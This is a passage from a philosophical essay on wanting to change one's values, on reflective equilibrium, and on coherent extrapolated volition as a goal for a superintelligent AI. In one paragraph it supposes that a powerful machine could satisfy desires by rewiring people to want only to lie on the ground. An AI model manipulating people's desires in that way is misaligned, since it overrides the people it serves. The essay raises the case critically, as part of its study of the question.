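Pettigrew's proposal divides a person into selves that mostly exist at different times, so it supports the conflict view less than it may seem to. The present self can endorse a change in values without wanting it. For example, it might adopt a child for the future self's sake without wanting to be a parent, much as people sometimes vote against their own interests to help others.

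### Chang on changing by choosing

In the cases so far, the change comes from something that happens after the choice, such as life with a child. Chang thinks a choice can also change a person directly. On most theories of rational choice, choosing something cannot itself give you a reason to choose it, because otherwise you could justify jumping off a cliff by choosing to jump.

Chang makes an exception for options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Slightly improving one option tests for this. If having a child and staying child-free were exactly equal for someone, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option. If it doesn't, and neither option was better to begin with, they are on a par. In that case, Chang argues, the person can commit to some feature of parenthood, such as the bond with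 a child, and the commitment gives them a new reason to become a parent. If having a child would clearly be worse for them, no commitment can make it the right choice. People who drift into parenthood because all their friends are having children haven't changed themselves in Chang's sense.

On this account, someone can come to favour parenthood without having been in conflict beforehand. Callard's objection to similar theories seems to apply here too. If the person commits because they already care about the bond, the value isn't new, and if they commit for no reason, the choice is arbitrary. Chang can answer that it isn't arbitrary to commit to something that already counts in an option's favour. But then the commitment gives more weight to an existing reason, and doesn't explain how a person comes to see an unfamiliar thing as good. The commitment may not change the person's feelings either.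 The music student could commit to music on the first day and still have to pinch herself that evening.

### Would a wholehearted preference already be in force?

Most of these cases are compatible with the commenter's claim that anyone who wholeheartedly preferred more fish would already be eating it. The music student doesn't yet love music wholeheartedly, so she is not a counterexample. She may wholeheartedly want to *learn* to love it, but she already acts on that preference by going to class. Callard herself says that people partly appreciate many of the values they don't fully appreciate, and her examples mainly show that this partial valuing is common.

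That is still a problem for the conflict view, because the student, like the admirers of Sparta, can want to value something more than she does. If her feelings lag behind her beliefs, we don't have to suppose that part of her prefers to stay bored.

Parenthood is a harder case for the premise. A couple about to adopt may wholeheartedly want to love their child, but they can't love that child yet because they don't know who it will be. They probably already value parental love in general, as defenders of the premise could point out, but they also want an attachment to a particular child, which they can't have until they meet the child. So the premise is false if it means that anyone who wholeheartedly wants to have a value already has it. It is more plausible if it means only that people who wholeheartedly prefer an available option will choose it, but then it doesn't show that the couple,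 or the student on her way to class, have conflicting preferences.

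## What each view implies for reflective equilibrium

Goetz's post was about where people's values would end up if they kept reflecting, and the dispute over wishes to change one's values affects the answer. If such a wish always comes from conflicting preferences, people reach reflective equilibrium once they resolve those conflicts. If people can also approve of changes without being in conflict, they reach it only when there are no more changes they would approve of, which could be long after their conflicts are resolved.

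### From rules of reasoning to a person's values

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium for rules of reasoning before anyone applied it to values. Someone who assumes that whatever has always happened will go on happening can predict that the sun will rise tomorrow. But the same rule implies that they will never die, since they have woken up every morning so far. They reject this conclusion, so they amend the rule. At other times they keep a rule and give up an inference, such as a gambler's hunch that black is due after five reds. Goodman thought that rules and inferences justify each other through these adjustments, and that neither needs any other justification.

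John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in 1971. When a moral judgement clashes with a principle, as in the case of the friend who missed a promised lunch, the person revises whichever seems less likely to be correct after due consideration. The reference article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls agrees with Goodman up to this point, which is called narrow equilibrium, but also requires the person to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for and against each. The result is wide equilibrium, which Norman Daniels described in 1979 as coherence among a person's judgements, principles and background theories, for instance about what people are like. Someone whose views on punishment fit together perfectly might still have to revise them after learning how little long sentences deter crime.

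*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares narrow equilibrium to a grammar, which describes rules that native speakers follow even though most of them couldn't state them. In the same way, the principles of narrow equilibrium can describe a person's moral "sensibility", whether or not it is a good one. According to *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Rawls's own account of wide equilibrium was also partly psychological, while Daniels's influential interpretation deliberately was not.

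If an equilibrium can describe someone's moral sense, it might also describe all of their values, so that what they really value is whatever they would value after enough reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended theories of this kind, which they called ideal preference theories, as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI. However, nobody can check a claim about what a person would value after years of reflection the way a linguist can check a grammar against what speakers say today.

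### Coherent extrapolated volition

The proposal that Goetz attacked is the best-known attempt to put such a theory to use. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

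Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. It has *spread* if it could easily come out in different ways. It is *muddled* if it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, ask its programmers or shut down rather than guess.

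Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, applies the same caution to disagreements between people. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people's tastes in pizza differ, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of pizza. The article also describes the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligent AI.

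The proposal draws on both views of wishing to change. Yudkowsky writes that "any given human is inconsistent under reflection" because we all have parts of ourselves that we would change if we could, which sounds like the conflict view. But learning where the diamond is changes Fred's choice without resolving any conflict, since he had none. The proposal also lets people's wishes about how their values are extrapolated affect the result, which makes sense only if people can approve of some ways of changing and not others.

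### How a conflict might end

The conflict view implies that a person without conflicting preferences doesn't want different values. But a person can stop wanting different values and still have conflicting preferences. Frankfurt's wanton addict, for example, can have conflicting desires without caring which one he acts on. Defenders of the conflict view should therefore say that people reach equilibrium when the conflict ends, and treat the end of the wish only as evidence of this.

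Even a real end to the conflict may not be an improvement. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a powerful machine built to satisfy human desires couldn't create a world that satisfies incoherent ones. It might satisfy people's desires better by rewiring them to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Nobody would then be in conflict or wish to be different. So it matters how a conflict ends, and it can end in at least three ways.

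One of the conflicting preferences may prevail in reflective equilibrium. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to be free of it one day. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because if Fred's hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. That can't be the whole reason, because if Fred's scruples faded instead, he might be embarrassed that he had ever had them.

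The details of the case give Yudkowsky a better reason. Fred hopes to lose his hatred by becoming a "celestial being", and Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth. But Fred's excuse for killing Steve would no longer hold up if he understood his own motives. This suggests favouring the side that remains after false beliefs are corrected. The same test gives a sensible answer for the man who wants to stop being attracted to his friend because he believes that homosexuality is wrong. It is less helpful for the reluctant eater, who may have no false beliefs about food. Arbital concedes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of them should control the others. A victory also may not last, since in Wei Dai's model the conscious side could settle all its conflicts and still have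 its values rewritten the following year.

The sides may also compromise. In an earlier post, *Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, Goetz argued against the simplest kind of compromise. The post represents a set of values as a network. Each value i has a strength vᵢ from 0 to 1, and each pair of values has a connection wᵢⱼ from −1 to 1, which measures how far the two recommend the same behaviour. Internal conflict is then

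IC = −Σ wᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

summed over all pairs, so that lower numbers mean less conflict. Goetz's example has three values. To make it concrete, suppose that loyalty always agrees with honesty and with kindness (both connections are 1), while honesty and kindness always disagree (−1).

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Kindness | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of values | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second set of values | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
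| Their average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| The average with honesty raised | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The average has more internal conflict than either of the original sets. It is also unstable, since a person who had these values could reduce the conflict by caring more about honesty. (Strictly, the three connections are impossible if they are correlations, as Goetz defines them, because two values that each agree perfectly with loyalty must agree with each other. Halving all three connections solves this problem, and the average is still worse, at −0.375 against −0.5.)

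Goetz also argues more generally that if you build new sets of values by taking each value at random from one of the original sets, they will have, on average, exactly as much conflict as the set you get by averaging the originals. In the example, the four equally likely combinations have conflicts of −1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.75. If evolution or careful thought has made people's values more coherent than random mixtures, choosing one person's values will usually produce less conflict than averaging everyone's.

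The post is about combining different people's values, which some readers expected coherent extrapolated volition to involve. Its argument applies to the parts of one person only if each part has its own fairly coherent set of values, and a craving for cake probably doesn't.

The third possibility is to choose whichever values fit together best. By Goetz's measure, though, more than one set of values can tie for best. Someone who cares fully about honesty, loyalty and kindness scores −1, the same as someone who has given up honesty or kindness altogether.

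A commenter on the post doubted that internal conflict is always worth reducing. A shopper who likes large loaves and low prices has conflicting values, because large loaves cost more, but nobody would advise them to start liking small or expensive loaves. Goetz replied that the model was meant for more abstract cases, such as trying to be both a soldier and a Christian who turns the other cheek, and that more conflict is worse even if people can't or shouldn't eliminate it. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that wanted only paperclips would have very consistent values. A third observed that people often reduce conflict through bias, for example by persuading themselves that a policy they favour has no serious drawbacks. These objections show that coherence can't be the only consideration in deciding how a conflict should end, though it may still have value.

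### Two endpoints

On the endorsement view, a person is in equilibrium when they would not approve of any further change to their values. The admirers of Sparta would still like to care more about courage, so they are not in equilibrium, even if none of them is conflicted. But a person can be in equilibrium while torn. Someone drawn to both honesty and kindness may think that a good person would be drawn to both, and not want to lose either feeling.

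There can be more than one such point. Suppose somebody often has to choose between honesty and kindness, and let w be the share of cases in which they choose honesty. They want to be consistent, so they decide each new case by recalling three cases at random from the previous round and doing what they did in most of them. Honesty wins if they chose it in all three, which has a probability of w³, or in exactly two, which has a probability of 3w²(1 − w). After each round of reflection, the share of cases in which honesty wins is therefore

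w³ + 3w²(1 − w) = 3w² − 2w³

The table follows two people who reflect in this way.

| Rounds of reflection | First person's w | Second person's w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The two began almost in agreement, but one ends up always choosing kindness and the other always choosing honesty. Neither made a mistake. They each followed their own precedents, as they had decided to do, and approved of every step.

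Setting w equal to 3w² − 2w³ gives three equilibria, at 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle one, an even compromise, is unstable because any small departure from it grows by about half in the next round. The number of equilibria depends on the method. Someone who recalled only one earlier case each time would side with honesty as often as before, so every starting point would be an equilibrium.

Real reflection may be similarly sensitive to small differences. A participant in one LessWrong discussion described how the order of thought experiments had shaped their moral views. They first considered a runaway trolley, where pulling a lever would kill one person and save five. After deciding to pull it, they gradually became more willing to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and then slightly more open to killing a healthy patient whose organs could save five others. They thought that people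 who heard about the patient first might develop quite different principles.

The person who starts at 0.45 approves of each step at the time. But if they could see the whole table in advance, they might refuse the first step, because they still care a good deal about honesty. Defenders of the endorsement view therefore have to say whether approval at each step is enough, or whether the person must also approve, before starting, of where the steps lead. Only the second requirement protects people from gradually giving up things they care about, but they often can't meet it because they don't know where reflection will take them.

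Philosophers have recently begun to study convergence with formal models. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, note that the method is very popular in ethics but that hardly anyone had tried to make it formally precise. Their model separates the equilibrium state from the process of reaching it. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated a formal model on a computer and found that it increases agreement but doesn't produce a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

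These results are compatible. In the honesty example, reflection removes many differences, since everyone who starts above 0.5 ends up in agreement, but it leaves two groups that disagree completely. We can't infer from the simulations how many groups real people would form, because that depends on how they actually reflect.

A commenter on *Value evolution* thought that even one person could end up in two very different places by chance, and suggested defining coherent extrapolated volition as the average of the possible results. If the person in the example were equally likely to start at 0.45 or 0.55, the average result would be 0.5. They would never reach this average by reflecting, and would probably not stay there if someone put them there. Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open when the possible results have a lot of spread seems better in this case.

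### Goetz's argument that reflection doesn't converge

Goetz doubted that reflection would lead to equilibrium. A superintelligent AI looking for one would learn new things and discover new possibilities, and would then have to re-evaluate everything it believed before, which would take it further from equilibrium. According to a comment in the thread, explorations of ideas make morality "more complex faster than they iron out the inconsistencies". Goetz's main historical example is Christianity, which brought pacifism and love of one's enemies into a culture that admired warriors.

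A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that in each round of reflection a person adopts one new moral concept and compares it with all the ones they already have. Half of these comparisons reveal a clash, and the person can resolve 10 clashes per round. The eleventh concept brings 5 new clashes, the twenty-first 10 and the thirty-first 15. From the twenty-second concept on, clashes appear faster than the person can resolve them.

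The result depends on people resolving clashes one at a time. A good principle can resolve many at once, and looking for such principles is a large part of what Goodman and Rawls recommended. A person could also stop adopting new concepts. That is easier in narrow equilibrium, because wide equilibrium requires people to consider unfamiliar theories. Goetz's argument is therefore a bigger problem for wide equilibrium.

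Other commenters also replied to Goetz, who had compared values to evolution, which supposedly never converges. One answered that people who design evolutionary algorithms have to work hard to stop them converging too early. Another pointed out that learning needn't reveal contradictions in an agent's values. An agent that values printing large prime numbers can learn a great deal about the world and still want to print them, though people's values are rarely that simple. A third said that coherent extrapolated volition starts from people's present values and resolves their inconsistencies in the way they would want if they had time to think it through, rather than trying to predict their future values.

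This last reply weakens the historical part of the argument. Another of Goetz's own claims also weakens it: that past moral changes happened because they were economically useful to people in power, not because anyone reflected. If that is right, we can learn very little from the history of morality about what reflection would do.

Some commenters disagreed about whether better knowledge alone would have ended American slavery. One argued that slavery depended on false beliefs, since its defenders wrote at length about the supposed inferiority of black people. Another replied that slavery required only that white people not care much about black people, and that false beliefs can support caring as well as indifference. If the first commenter is right, learning the facts would have moved most people in the same direction. If the second is right, two people could know all the same facts, reflect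 indefinitely, and still settle on opposite values.

### Whether the endpoint is what a person values

Even if reflection reaches a result, it is not obvious that people should accept it as what they really value. A novel might contain no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turn altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether ideal reflection would include reading it. They might call it brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards they would say it had opened their eyes. On an ideal preference theory, no further fact about their values could settle the question, because their real values are whatever ideal reflection would produce.

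They could choose a method of reflection based on their present attitudes and leave the novel out, but people's attitudes to methods can be mistaken or conflicting too. They could instead choose the method they would choose after ideal reflection, but they would first need to know which method of reflection is ideal. Nor is a method justified just because people who used it would approve of it, since brainwashing can make people approve of having been brainwashed.

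Scale is also a problem, because nobody with a human brain could have all the information relevant to their values. A version of you that did might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and you might not understand what it wanted. Suppose it asks you to give up a world full of happy puppies for an intricate pattern of light and mirrors, and can say only that the pattern is a little like happiness. You would have no way to tell whether it had discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything you care about.

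Yudkowsky would give such distant selves more power to forbid than to command. If our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it is a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. This is sensible when a mistake would be hard to undo, although a veto people can't understand could also deny them something they want.

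Much smaller changes in knowledge raise the same worry. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation turns out. If the hunter learned everything the scientist knows, he might come to share the scientist's interests. An AI that acted on those interests would do little to help him hunt.

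Two participants in another LessWrong discussion disagreed about which values to call their own. One hesitated to call their current values their own because those values were inconsistent, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The other hesitated to say this of the values they would hold in reflective equilibrium, because reaching it might change them drastically.

The first worry seems exaggerated. Arbital describes someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular, like the stamp collector's, but who still definitely prefers a pizza without poison. A friend could help by offering all three toppings at once, or by pointing out the circle and asking again. An inconsistency about toppings doesn't make a person's other preferences useless as a guide.

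The second worry is more serious. The person who starts at 0.45 chooses honesty in almost half of cases. If people's real values are the ones they would have in equilibrium, this person doesn't really care about honesty at all, and the person who starts at 0.55 doesn't really care about kindness. Both claims are false of the people doing the reflecting. The equilibrium may be a good prediction of what they will value, or a reason for them to reconsider, but it doesn't describe what they value now.

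For this reason, it may be better to treat idealised versions of oneself as advisers. People can take seriously what they would think if they knew more, and still decide whether to agree. If someone learned that their idealised self would be very cruel, they wouldn't have to accept its values. This suits the endorsement view, because an idealised self's approval of a change is not the actual person's approval.

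### What each view advises

The two views agree about some cases. Both imply that Fred should get box B, since correcting a factual mistake doesn't depend on whether his preferences conflict. Both also imply that the agent that values meat at 10 and fish at 6 has nothing to revise, as long as it cares only about what it eats and nobody offers it a reward for changing. Finally, both allow more than one equilibrium, because a conflict can be resolved in several ways and approved revisions can lead to different final values.

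The two views have different implications for people who are at peace with their values. On the conflict view, such people have no unmet wish to change, so they have nothing to settle by reflecting. On the endorsement view, they might still approve of changes they haven't thought of, and the only way to find out is to consider some. The warriors of the *Iliad* could be in equilibrium by the first standard and still be far from it by the second.

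The two views also imply different advice for someone who is torn. If the reluctant eater consists of two parts with opposite preferences, they need to decide how much each part counts, and the part that wants a second helping may have a reasonable claim to a larger dinner. On the endorsement view, they can ask whether they would approve of having a smaller appetite, given both the pleasure they would lose and the health they would gain. If they would, they have a good reason to change the appetite and no need to compromise between two sets of preferences.

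An AI built to extrapolate people's values would face the same choice if it could either reduce the reluctant eater's appetite or leave it alone. Designers who accept the conflict view have to specify which part of the person the AI should follow, or how it should weigh the parts against each other. Those who accept the endorsement view have to specify whether the AI should seek the approval of the person who is hungry tonight or of the person who would exist after the change.
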